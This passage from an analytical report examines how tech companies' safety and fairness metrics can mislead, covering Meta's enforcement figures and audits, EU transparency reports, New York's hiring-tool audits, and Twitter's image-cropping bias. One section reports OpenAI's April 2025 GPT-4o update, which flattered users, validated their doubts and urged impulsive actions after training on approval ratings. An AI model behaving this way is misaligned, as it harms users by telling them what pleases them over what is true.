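The order also creates a new metric by requiring Meta to report its "rates of detection" of new child sexual abuse material and improve them by at least 5% in five years, but it doesn't define these rates. A true detection rate is the share of all such material that Meta finds, which would require an estimate of how much it misses. If Meta instead reported the share of removed material that its software found first, it could reach the target by acting on fewer user reports, as the invented platform did to raise its proactive rate. The 5% could also mean either a relative increase or five percentage points, so from a starting rate of 60%, the target could be 63% or 65%.

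The judge dealt better with the tips that Meta sends to the authorities about suspected child abuse. The number of tips can overstate Meta's diligence. Jonathan Talley, who commands the state's unit for internet crimes against children, testified that most of Meta's were "junk tips". Police also needed a warrant to open about 75% of them, because nobody at Meta had looked at the material first. Meta must now have a person review every report of new material involving New Mexico users before sending it, which should raise precision.

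New Mexico had also asked for an independent monitor. Biedscheid refused, saying that the state's standards for judging compliance were extremely vague and that someone monitoring a factory's pollution normally has set limits to check against.

Meta has said it will appeal this ruling as well, according to PBS News, which adds that the safeguards apply only to children in New Mexico and have no deadline. The two penalties total $942 million, compared with a 2025 profit of about $60 billion (Fortune, 2026). Béjar testified against Meta again in August, at a federal trial in Oakland, California (Ruwitch, 2026, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*).

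### The 99% claim

New Mexico had sued Facebook separately in 2021, mainly over privacy. When that case went to a jury in September 2026, the company's lawyers again relied on a very high percentage. Schuettler (2026) reports in *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* that they argued Facebook removes 99% of content that violates its standards.

The figure is hard to believe if it means 99% of all violating content. Five years earlier, Facebook's own staff had put automated removals at 3% to 5% of hate speech views, and the engineer who wrote in 2019 had doubted that this share could soon pass 20%. The 99% is much more likely to be a proactive rate, meaning the share of removed content that Facebook found before users reported it. That rate was already over 97% in 2021. Either the lawyers or the news report seems to have presented it as the share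 of violating content that Facebook removes. Rosen had complained in 2021 that people misread the proactive rate this way, and in this case the misreading favoured the company.

It is not entirely clear what the jury decided about the claims about removal. Schuettler writes that jurors found the state had not proved that Facebook made false claims about removing harmful content, including misinformation about COVID-19. However, Hendricks (2026) reports in *Potential $219 billion penalty* wilful violations in all five categories of statement, including hate speech and misinformation. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* also lists hate speech among the subjects of 26 wilful lies.

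The accounts may be compatible. Jurors sided with the state on 31 of 34 questions, so the state could have lost on the claims about removal but won on other statements about hate speech. Without the answers to the individual questions, the verdict can't be used as evidence for or against Facebook's removal statistics.

PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) reported that on 21 October Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. Most of the coverage concerned privacy. More than 18 million of the 43.9 million violations, the largest category, involved Facebook's response after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica harvested users' data.

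Meta's lawyers had asked for a penalty of no more than $3.45 billion. They argued, according to Hendricks (2026) in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, that a massive fine would be unconstitutional and that the state had never shown that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or suffered from them. Whatever the legal merit of the second argument, the evidence about safety metrics does have a gap here. Evidence that a figure could mislead people is common, but very few studies or lawsuits have shown that particular users stayed on a platform because of one. Torrez said that Meta had signalled it would appeal, which could take three or four years.

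### Scam advertisements

The state's lawyers in these cases accused Meta of publishing misleading figures. At the end of 2025, Reuters reported on a different practice, based on internal documents about scam advertisements. Meta keeps a public, searchable library of the advertisements on its platforms, and regulators in Japan had used it to look for scams. Reuters reported that Meta's staff worked out which search terms people were using, ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found. Meta responded that this also removes the advertisements from its platforms, so users see fewer scams.

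Deleting the scam advertisements that a regulator's searches find can change what the regulator sees far more than what users see. Suppose a platform carries 10,000 scam advertisements and a regulator's usual searches find 400 of them. If staff delete 380 of those, the regulator sees a drop of 95%, while the total falls by less than 4%. Searches for well-known scams were already an unrepresentative sample, and they became much less representative once Meta knew which searches regulators used.

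A lawsuit filed in May 2026, *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), draws on Reuters' reporting and alleges that Meta's tools make the problem worse. Advertisers can use Meta's AI to generate many versions of an advertisement, and Zuckerberg has spoken of "like, 4,000 different versions". A Reuters reporter tried the tools, which produced versions that the reporter considered more misleading than the original and declined to post.

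If a scammer can produce 4,000 versions of an advertisement, the number that Meta removes is also a poor measure of success. Meta could delete 97.5% of them, and the remaining 100 might still reach as many people as the scammer can pay for. An outside body could get a more reliable figure by drawing a random sample of the advertisements that people view and checking how many are scams. Meta's staff could not improve that figure by cleaning up a few popular searches. Facebook uses the same method to estimate the prevalence of hate speech, except that here someone other than Meta would draw the sample and decide what counts as a scam.

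## Commissioned and legally required audits

In 2021, Rosen defended Facebook's figures by pointing to outside experts who had already assessed them and to an independent audit still to come. These two checks had different purposes. An auditor can examine whether a company calculated a number the way it says it did, or whether that number is the right one for judging the system. Confirming that a proactive rate was calculated correctly doesn't show how much the platform missed, because the rate covers only removed content.

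### The advisory group

The experts belonged to the Data Transparency Advisory Group, which Facebook set up in 2018. Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale University chaired it. According to Princeton SPIA (2019), Facebook paid the members in full before they wrote their report, so the fee could not depend on their conclusions.

Facebook mainly asked the group whether its published metrics were accurate and meaningful. Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019) explains that members received confidential details and could question engineers, but did not audit the underlying data, so they judged the methods as Facebook described them. Plumb's report for Facebook, *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), says that the group found the metrics reasonable and compared prevalence with official crime statistics. The group also approved of how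 Facebook checked its reviewers' accuracy, "if executed as described".

The group's 15 recommendations were more critical than that verdict.

| What the group recommended | Facebook's reply |
|---|---|
| Publish accuracy rates | Hard to define, because reasonable people disagree about some posts |
| Report the content acted on as a share of all violating content | Would require a new way of counting violating posts |
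| Compare reviewers' judgements with users' | Not a meaningful measure, because users often don't know the rules |
| Break prevalence down by subpopulation | Possibly not feasible with the current sampling method |

The second recommendation would have given the public the figure that the proactive rate leaves out. Facebook raised the serious technical objection that it samples views, and a few posts get most of the views, so the sample is a poor guide to the number of posts. But a Facebook engineer's internal estimate from 2019 used views instead of posts, which suggests that Facebook could have published a rough version of the figure.

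The advisory group had noticed the gap two years before the leak, but it could only make recommendations. Facebook did start publishing how much content users appealed and how much it restored, partly because of the group's advice.

### EY's assessment

Facebook (now Meta) announced a second check of its enforcement metrics in *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics*, where Sarang (2020) wrote that "no company should grade its own homework." The company hired the accounting firm EY to examine its figures for the last quarter of 2021. According to Sarang's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*, EY inspected records, recalculated figures and questioned staff. Under one of the controls EY assessed, Meta computes each metric at least twice and investigates any difference above 0.1% (Meta, 2022).

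EY concluded in its opinion in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) that Meta's claims about its controls and calculations were "fairly stated, in all material respects". EY gave no opinion on Meta's rules or on Meta's "identifying, labeling, or actioning" of content.

That exclusion affects prevalence, because the estimate depends on how reviewers label a sample. At least two people review each item, and another settles disagreements. But if they all follow a rule that leaves out sarcastic bullying, recalculating the estimate will repeat the omission. Meta also disclosed, in an appendix that EY did not examine, that prevalence did not cover every language.

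The proactive rate for hate speech on Facebook was 95.9%. In the statement that EY examined, Meta described the rate as "an indicator of how effectively we detected violations". Rosen had conceded seven months earlier that the rate doesn't show what the software misses. EY's approval of the calculation could therefore have made readers more confident in the mistaken belief that the rate measured the share of hate speech Meta detected.

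The same tables showed how much content Facebook restored, which is a better clue about mistakes. Facebook took action on 1.6 million pieces of content for organised hate and restored about 127,000, or 8%. For hate speech in general, it restored 1.7%. These percentages are approximate because some restored posts may have been taken down in an earlier quarter. They also leave out wrongful removals that Facebook never reversed.

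### Arabic and Hebrew

While EY was working on the figures, the consultancy BSR was reviewing how Meta had moderated content during the fighting in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, had called for an independent examination of possible bias in the moderation of Arabic and Hebrew content. BSR (2022) interviewed staff and affected users, studied individual cases and compared internal data for the two languages.

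BSR found different errors in each. Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user, and left up more Hebrew content that broke its rules. BSR traced these errors to several likely causes:

- Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but none that worked in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators just before the crisis.
- The Arabic software was probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, and Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who didn't know that dialect.
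- A contractor's employee blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, the name of one of Islam's holiest mosques, while copying terms from an American sanctions list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade.

Meta's software also had a much higher proactive detection rate for potentially violating content in Arabic than in Hebrew. Using that rate to judge moderation quality would have ranked Arabic above Hebrew, even though Arabic speakers had more content wrongly removed. Neither the advisory group nor EY had compared languages or traced mistaken decisions to their causes.

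BSR found no intentional bias, but found that Meta's policies and practices affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently. Its evidence for the size of the difference is weak, because nobody knew how much violating content there was in each language and BSR considered the internal data too poor to publish. BSR also warned readers not to treat its review as an audit. Its evidence that Meta had no working classifier for Hebrew is much stronger, because that finding does not depend on estimating an error rate.

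In response, Meta promised to carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations fully and four partly, and to study six more (Sissons, 2022, *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta’s Human Rights Impact*). It also launched a Hebrew classifier. In *Israel and Palestine*, the free speech organisation ARTICLE 19 later asked Meta to publish the classifier's accuracy, precision and recall. In August 2024, a former employee said that Meta still didn't have the same processes for Arabic and Hebrew, according to The New Arab's *Documents reveal Meta’s bias in moderating Arabic content over Hebrew* (2024).

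In its final update, Meta (2025) reported that it had fully implemented 16 of the 21 recommendations. It had previously listed four of these under "no further action" because it was already doing them before the review. Since November 2024, Meta has sent Arabic posts to moderators who are likely to know the dialect. It expects this to reduce errors, but the update gives no error rate from before or after the change. Citing limited resources, Meta also dropped the idea of tracking how common hate speech against each protected group is. The advisory group had asked for prevalence by subpopulation six years earlier.

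### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes some of these voluntary disclosures mandatory. Platforms must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Those with at least 45 million users in the EU must also break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. Since July 2025, a common template has required platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall, and explain how they calculated them. Recall is the share of violating content that a system catches, or one minus the false negative rate.

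*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports in this format, which cover the second half of 2025. The platforms reported the first three columns of figures below, and the last column can be calculated from them.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested cases that broke the rules |
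|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | about 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | roughly 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | roughly 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | no possible value |

Let *v* be the share of tested cases that truly break the rules, *A* the accuracy, *P* the precision and *R* the recall. The system misses *v*(1 − *R*) of all cases and wrongly flags *vR*(1 − *P*)/*P*. Together these are all its errors, so:

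1 − *A* = *v*[(1 − *R*) + *R*(1 − *P*)/*P*]

For YouTube, this gives a *v* of about 1.1%. Software that never flagged anything would also have been 98.9% accurate. For TikTok, *v* is about 96%, so its accuracy figure seems to come from a test made up almost entirely of violating content. The two accuracy figures therefore can't show which platform moderates better.

Snapchat's three figures are inconsistent, because a precision of 94% and a recall of 95% imply an accuracy of at least about 88%, whatever the mix of cases. Snapchat must have measured them on different cases or made a mistake. Other platforms may also have used different samples for different figures, in which case the implied shares are wrong. YouTube's recall is so low that it more likely reflects an unusual definition than software that misses almost everything.

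Facebook's recall of 52% is a more useful disclosure. It is close to the kind of figure the advisory group requested in 2019, and it gives a very different impression from a proactive rate above 95%. It can't be compared with the leaked estimates, which covered only hate speech and counted views.

Facebook and Instagram reported by language for all 24 official EU languages, but X did so for only seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest did neither. A figure for Belgium mixes Dutch, French and German, so it could hide the kind of difference that BSR found between Arabic and Hebrew.

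Trujillo and colleagues also compared the reports with an EU database in which platforms must record the reasons for each moderation decision. YouTube reported about 30 million actions it took on its own initiative under its terms, but the database held only 170,000. X reported 388,000 actions after users' notices of illegal content, but the database held none. The researchers could find these gaps without access to the companies' systems because the law required two records of the same activity.

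### An error rate without a target

The law does not define "accuracy". Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that a platform could count every removal as correct unless a user successfully appeals, and then raise its reported accuracy by granting fewer appeals. The law also doesn't require platforms to declare in advance how many errors they consider acceptable, so a platform can report a bad result without missing any target it had declared.

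The three researchers, all at Meta, show how a declared target would make the figures testable. When a platform reverses a removal on the original evidence, it admits an error, so at least as many removals were wrongful as were reversed this way. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, promises an error rate of at most 3% and reverses 47,000 of the removals. The target allowed 30,000 errors, so the platform has missed it. Even if a third of the reversals were made out of goodwill, more than 31,000 admitted errors would remain.

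The people who appeal don't need to be representative, because errors that nobody appeals can only raise the total. But the test can't show that a platform is accurate, since a platform with few reversals may just reject most appeals. The test must also count only reversals of the same million removals, not every reversal the platform made in the same months.

Agarwal and colleagues cite the European Commission's figure that users contested about 165 million moderation decisions over two years and that platforms overturned about 30% of them. People mostly appeal when they think the platform was wrong, so this is not the error rate of moderation as a whole.

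### Yearly audits

The largest platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. Zornetta (2026) considers this one of the act's most significant innovations, because outsiders had long been unable to verify what platforms disclosed. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, and a firm that has sold the platform related services, such as content moderation, cannot be its auditor. However, *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that the same compliance officer is responsible for managing a platform's risks and organising its audit, and compares such problems with those of financial auditing.

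The first audit reports came out in late 2024. EY audited Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026). The references in *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) list further EY audits of YouTube, Snapchat, Pinterest, Apple's App Store and several other Google services. Because EY audits so many platforms, a weakness in its method may affect all of them.

The missing languages and mismatched records in the reports for late 2025 show that the first audits had not made platforms' disclosures reliable. This is only weak evidence against the auditors, since the template was new and the auditors had not yet seen those reports. Auditors also check compliance with the law, and as long as the law leaves "accuracy" undefined, a platform can comply by publishing a figure from which readers learn little about its mistakes.

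### New York City's single metric

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers may use software to screen job applicants only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results.

The city's rules require auditors to use a metric called the impact ratio. It is the share of a group that the tool selects, divided by the share it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum, though American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

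Anyone with the counts can check an impact ratio, and the results for different tools are easy to compare. But a tool that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1, so the ratio doesn't show whether a tool finds good candidates. It can also miss bias in tools that give applicants a score. For these, the rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, but if the employer interviews only the top 100 and 80 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's.

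Few employers published any ratios. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the legally required notices to applicants. The other employers may still have complied, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. That could mean the tools treat groups similarly, or that employers with worse results stopped using their tools or decided the law didn't apply.

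In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement of the law. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years, but three quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. By contrast, yearly reviews were mandatory for PATTERN, the US Justice Department's risk score for prisoners, and one of those reviews exposed scoring errors.

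### What the auditor gets to see

Even a well-chosen metric can be inaccurate if the auditor receives poor data. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) studied this problem by simulating audits. They trained one model to predict reoffending among people on parole in Georgia and another to predict who had public health insurance in New York. They then gave a simulated auditor several kinds of reduced data and compared the auditor's estimates of racial gaps in the predictions with the gaps measured on the full audit data.

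| Data the auditor received | Result |
|---|---|
| Counts of right and wrong predictions for each group, with random noise to protect privacy | Reliable for samples above 5,000, unless the noise was extreme |
| 1,000 individual records | More than 10% of samples pointed to the wrong group as disadvantaged |
| 500 individual records | 25% of samples pointed to the wrong group |
| Individual records without an important input to the model | Could hide a large gap |
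| Artificial records designed to resemble the real ones | Understated gaps of every size |

The results for 500 and 1,000 records come from the parole model, which had a true gap of seven percentage points. A small sample would rarely make a large gap appear to favour the wrong group, but it could still misstate the gap's size. The artificial records are the most worrying case, because a company could hand over thousands of them and appear cooperative. One method of generating them made every model look fair, however biased.

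The reliable option in the first row, group counts, requires very little disclosure. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only group counts for an algorithm that flagged possible childcare benefit fraud, and its analysis still served as legal evidence of indirect discrimination. But Zaccour and colleagues warn that counts should not replace individual records, which an auditor needs to explain a gap. Their simulations also assume that the auditor knows each person's race and true outcome. The assumption about outcomes would fail for COMPAS if arrests were a poor measure of crime, and more records would not have helped.

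### The case for narrow assurance

An assessment like EY's can test whether a company counted correctly, which an auditor who receives only totals has to take on trust. Meta had EY apply the framework that Meta uses for its financial reporting controls. Accountants can repeat this work every year, and two of them with the same records should reach the same result, whereas teams repeating BSR's interviews might not agree so closely.

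Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* records a calculation error in which a faulty query slightly overstated the prevalence of fake accounts in early 2024. It also notes that proactive rates rose for several types of violation in late 2023 when Meta updated its method. Without that note, readers could easily have mistaken the rise for better detection.

Companies also have a reasonable case against a prescribed accuracy measure. Reviewers disagree about borderline posts, and Agarwal and colleagues argue that forcing all platforms to use the same faulty method is worse than letting them use different methods and disclose them. New York's median rule supports their point. But they also argue that a platform can commit to a target even if the law doesn't dictate how to measure it.

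Keeping an audit narrow is a good way to make it dependable, as long as the company doesn't use the result to support a broader claim. A narrow audit can also cover more than global averages. EY could have checked separate prevalence figures for Arabic and Hebrew in the same way as the worldwide one if Meta had sampled enough views in each language and published the results.

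## Studies and accounts from inside the companies

EY could confirm that Meta calculated its enforcement figures properly, but not why Meta chose them or whether any employees objected. Evidence about such choices comes mostly from employee interviews and surveys, and from the explanations companies publish after a product fails.

### How teams learn about failures

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) draws on interviews with 35 people from 25 product teams at ten major companies and a survey of 267 people who worked on machine learning products. The interviewees' products included chatbots, speech recognition, image captioning and hiring software.

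Many teams relied on complaints to find problems. A software engineer told the researchers that a team has to release its model, and then "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". In the survey, 51% said it was very or extremely accurate that their team often discovered serious problems only after release, despite running user studies. But people can complain only about failures they can see, and a job applicant whom hiring software ranks too low has no way of noticing.

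User studies can miss problems because they are small. A chatbot researcher said the team recruited eight or ten people at a time. If a group makes up 5% of users, a random sample of ten will include nobody from that group about 60% of the time.

Teams also lacked the data to break errors down by group. American schools typically don't let companies collect pupils' race or gender. Some teams tried using the demographics of the whole school instead, but these can be misleading if only gifted or remedial pupils use the product. A team that made hiring software built a tool to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses. The team decided not to use the tool, which one of its data scientists called "buggy".

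Only 23% of respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that their team had a fairness metric, and 20% said the same of automated fairness tests. The survey asked only about 70 people these questions, so the percentages are rough. Several teams had searched the research literature for a metric but often found none that fitted their product.

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined papers from leading conferences on computer vision and language processing. Most relied on a handful of methods that score a model's predictions without considering where people will use it. These methods also tend to treat all errors as equivalent, so calling a female doctor a nurse lowers a captioning model's score no more than calling a sofa a chair. One team in Holstein's study caught its captioning model calling female doctors nurses because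 the team had discussed likely failures beforehand and built its test set to look for them.

### Product goals and the power to stop a release

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations who worked on making AI products fairer or more accountable. Most said their employers judged them on work that brought in revenue. Those in product teams often had to express their results as clicks, new users or lost customers. A fix that halves errors for 2% of users may hardly change those totals, so it can look like wasted effort. Some interviewees thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than no metrics.

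Eleven of the 26 did this work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were close to release. Some interviewees also got their managers' attention by appealing to the fear of bad publicity, asking "What if ProPublica found out about ...?" in meetings.

Employees who found a problem could not necessarily stop a release. One data scientist told Rakova and colleagues that more senior people made the decisions and "weren't open for scrutinization". *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) found that AI ethics workers had to rely on personal influence because they had little formal authority. They often took considerable personal risks in companies that put products and performance metrics first.

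Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop at a machine learning conference. Several groups of participants proposed giving employees, oversight committees, investors and board members the power to veto an AI system, with nobody able to overrule them. The participants were already interested in the subject, and the workshop did not test the idea. Such a broad veto would address the lack of authority, but it would also let one person stop a useful product on weak evidence.

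Disaggregated evaluation is open to the same commercial pressures. Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, interviewed and held workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three companies. They found that teams put customers ahead of marginalised groups for business reasons, and that pressure to release products at scale also affected fairness work. A company can therefore publish a breakdown by group that leaves out the people its product is most likely to fail.

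Some staff get around the lack of support by attaching fairness checks to something the company already requires, such as a privacy assessment. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (2023), which draws on five workshops and 17 interviews at 12 organisations, describes this tactic. This gets the checks scheduled, but a form designed to protect personal data may not include questions about error rates.

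### How far to trust the interviews

These studies cannot show how common each problem is in the industry. Holstein et al. and Rakova et al. found participants largely through personal contacts, who then recommended others. Holstein et al. also approached teams whose products the press had criticised, but many people declined to take part because they feared leaks. The researchers suspect that their interviewees were unusually motivated, in which case an ordinary team may do even less testing. But people who work on fairness have a reason to believe that their managers undervalue it, and neither group of researchers checked the interviewees' accounts against release records.

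The studies are more convincing about how failures go unnoticed, because people in different jobs and companies described the same obstacles. Later interviews suggest that some of these obstacles persist. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on 26 interviews across 23 countries, found that many projects still had no formal techniques for ensuring fairness, and that only a few participants reported using explicit fairness metrics.

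### Twitter's image cropping

In 2018 Twitter began using a machine learning model to crop photographs for its timeline. Its developers had trained it on records of where people look in a picture. The model scored each part of a photograph by how likely it was to attract attention, and the software cropped around the highest-scoring point. If two people stood far apart, the preview might show only one of them.

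In September 2020, Twitter users posted tall images with a Black face at one end and a white face at the other, and complained that the site's preview favoured the white face. The best-known example paired Barack Obama with Senator Mitch McConnell. NPR's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* (2020) quotes Twitter's reply that its own testing didn't "find evidence of racial or gender bias".

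Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) described that test, which the company said it ran before launch. Staff put two faces into one image and recorded which face contained the highest-scoring point. They repeated this 200 times for each of four comparisons: white and Black, white and Indian, white and Asian, and male and female.

Twitter's statement that it had found no bias was accurate, but the test had only 200 trials, so it was weak evidence that there was none. The margin of error for a test of that size is about seven percentage points either way. If the model chose white faces over Black ones 54% of the time, the test would detect the preference only about once in five attempts. Roughly 1,200 trials would have raised the chance to 80%, and each extra trial needs little computing time. The company did not say whether a worse result would have delayed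 the launch.

The users' examples were weak evidence too, since a few striking images cannot establish a pattern. One user ran a more careful experiment with 92 pairs of portraits on a white background, and the model favoured the Black faces.

Twitter then had its own researchers repeat the analysis on a much larger scale. In *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra used photographs of celebrities and ran 10,000 trials for each pair of groups. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports that the model chose women over men 58% of the time and white people over Black people 54% of the time. The racial gap was larger among women than among men, which the original test could not have shown because it never combined race with gender.

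The researchers put their margin of error at one percentage point, but this covers only the variation from randomly pairing photographs within their collection. The smallest group had 213 photographs, so a different set of celebrities could have changed the results by more than a point.

A different test setup changed the results considerably. In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane tested Twitter's model from outside the company. For each comparison, they used 500 pairs of standardised portraits, arranged in the same tall layout as the Obama and McConnell image.

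| How often the model chose the first group | Twitter's researchers | Outside researchers |
|---|---|---|
| White women over Black women | 57% | 82% |
| White men over Black men | 52% | 59% |
| White women over Black men | 64% | 90% |

The user who found a preference for Black faces took portraits from the same collection as Prabhu and colleagues. Yee and colleagues suspected that the model responded to contrast with the background but had not established this. Prabhu and colleagues warn that a small change in shape, lighting or background could "radically transform" the results, so a company could easily find a test that made its product look fair. None of these percentages is therefore a reliable estimate of how often the model favoured white people in ordinary posts.

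Users had also complained that previews showed women's bodies instead of their faces. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photographs of each gender and found that about three in every 100 were cropped away from the head, usually because of something like the number on a sports shirt. Prabhu and colleagues collected 336 full-length photographs of women at red-carpet events, standing in front of company logos. Twitter's model cropped 138 of these (41%) to the body.

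The two results are compatible because the model tended to crop toward text and logos. Prabhu and colleagues deliberately chose the kind of picture users had complained about, so 41% is not the rate for all photographs of women. But a low average did not address the complaints of users who posted photographs from award ceremonies. Google's and Apple's cropping models almost always kept the face in the crop when given the same photographs, which suggests the problem was avoidable.

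### What Twitter changed

Twitter promised in October 2020 to rely less on automatic cropping, more than seven months before it published the new measurements. In March 2021 it began testing full display of photos with standard proportions in its mobile apps, and in May it released this change to everyone. The public complaints therefore prompted the change, although the internal analysis may have helped Twitter complete it.

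Yee and colleagues argued that equal percentages would not have justified keeping the model. Software that chose each group exactly half the time would still take the cropping decision away from the person posting the picture. It would also make that decision without using the caption, which might describe the two people as engineers or as criminals. Twitter agreed that "how to crop an image is a decision best made by people".

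That summer the company offered prizes to outsiders who found further harms in the model. The Next Web (2021) reports that the winner, Bogdan Kulynych, generated realistic faces with different features and found that the model favoured people who looked slim and young and had light or warm skin. The internal analysis had not covered weight or age.

Two of the three researchers belonged to Twitter's ethics team for machine learning. The team's leader, Rumman Chowdhury, had also worked on the interview study with Rakova. VentureBeat's *Why Meta and Twitter's AI and ML layoffs matter* reports that Twitter dismissed the whole team in its mass layoffs of November 2022, days after Elon Musk took control. Twitter had publicly corrected a misleading result, but its ability to do so again depended on this team.

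### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

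OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more answers like those that score well. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

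Before the release, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence about the new model.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users (an A/B test) | Users seemed to like the model |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None |

OpenAI's managers had to decide whether to hold back a model, despite its good results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". They released it because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", which OpenAI later called the wrong decision. Few companies admit so plainly that they released a system because of a favourable metric, although the documents of Britain's police chiefs on the reversed face recognition threshold contain similar evidence.

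The user trial was a poor check on this particular update. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, user preferences and product usage. OpenAI had trained the updated model to do well on those same ratings, so a good trial result was partly to be expected. Users may also enjoy flattering advice at first and regret it a month later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter account, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

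An average can also hide rare but serious harm. If an update slightly pleased most people but encouraged one user in a thousand to do something dangerous, its average rating would probably rise. With 500 million weekly users, one in a thousand would be half a million people.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over its testers' doubts. That is easier to see in hindsight. According to OpenAI, the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. If a few testers feel uneasy about most updates, blocking every update that makes a tester uneasy would stop many good ones. OpenAI did not say how often testers had raised similar doubts before a harmless release, which would be useful to know.

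OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### Whether the changes lasted

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Its release notes would describe the known limitations of even small updates.

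There is some evidence that OpenAI kept using the sycophancy tests. The GPT-5 system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the model in August 2025, included a sycophancy score, where lower is better. GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In an early sample of real conversations, sycophantic answers were less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

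OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a training signal for GPT-5. This is a sensible way to reduce flattery, but it makes a good result on a similar test less informative, as happened with the thumbs-up ratings. The sample of real conversations is better evidence, though OpenAI again did the measuring. Neither result shows whether testers can now stop a release. A record of updates that OpenAI delayed because of the testers' doubts would be much more convincing.

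A company also decides what to reveal about its own mistakes. OpenAI at first blamed short-term feedback and did not mention that testers had raised doubts. Without its later, longer account, outsiders might never have learned that it had overruled the testers. That account is credible on this point because the admission was embarrassing. But it omits the test scores and the size of the user trial, so readers cannot check how good the "generally good" results were. Twitter gave the number of trials in its original test and later released its code, so outsiders could see that the test had been too small and try the model on other photographs.

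### Model cards

One proposed remedy is to publish the conditions of a test along with its result. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed that every released model come with a short document, called a model card, that describes its intended uses, test data and known limitations. The card also reports results for different groups and for combinations such as race and gender. A card for Twitter's cropping model would have shown that the company had run only 200 trials per comparison and had not looked at Black women separately.

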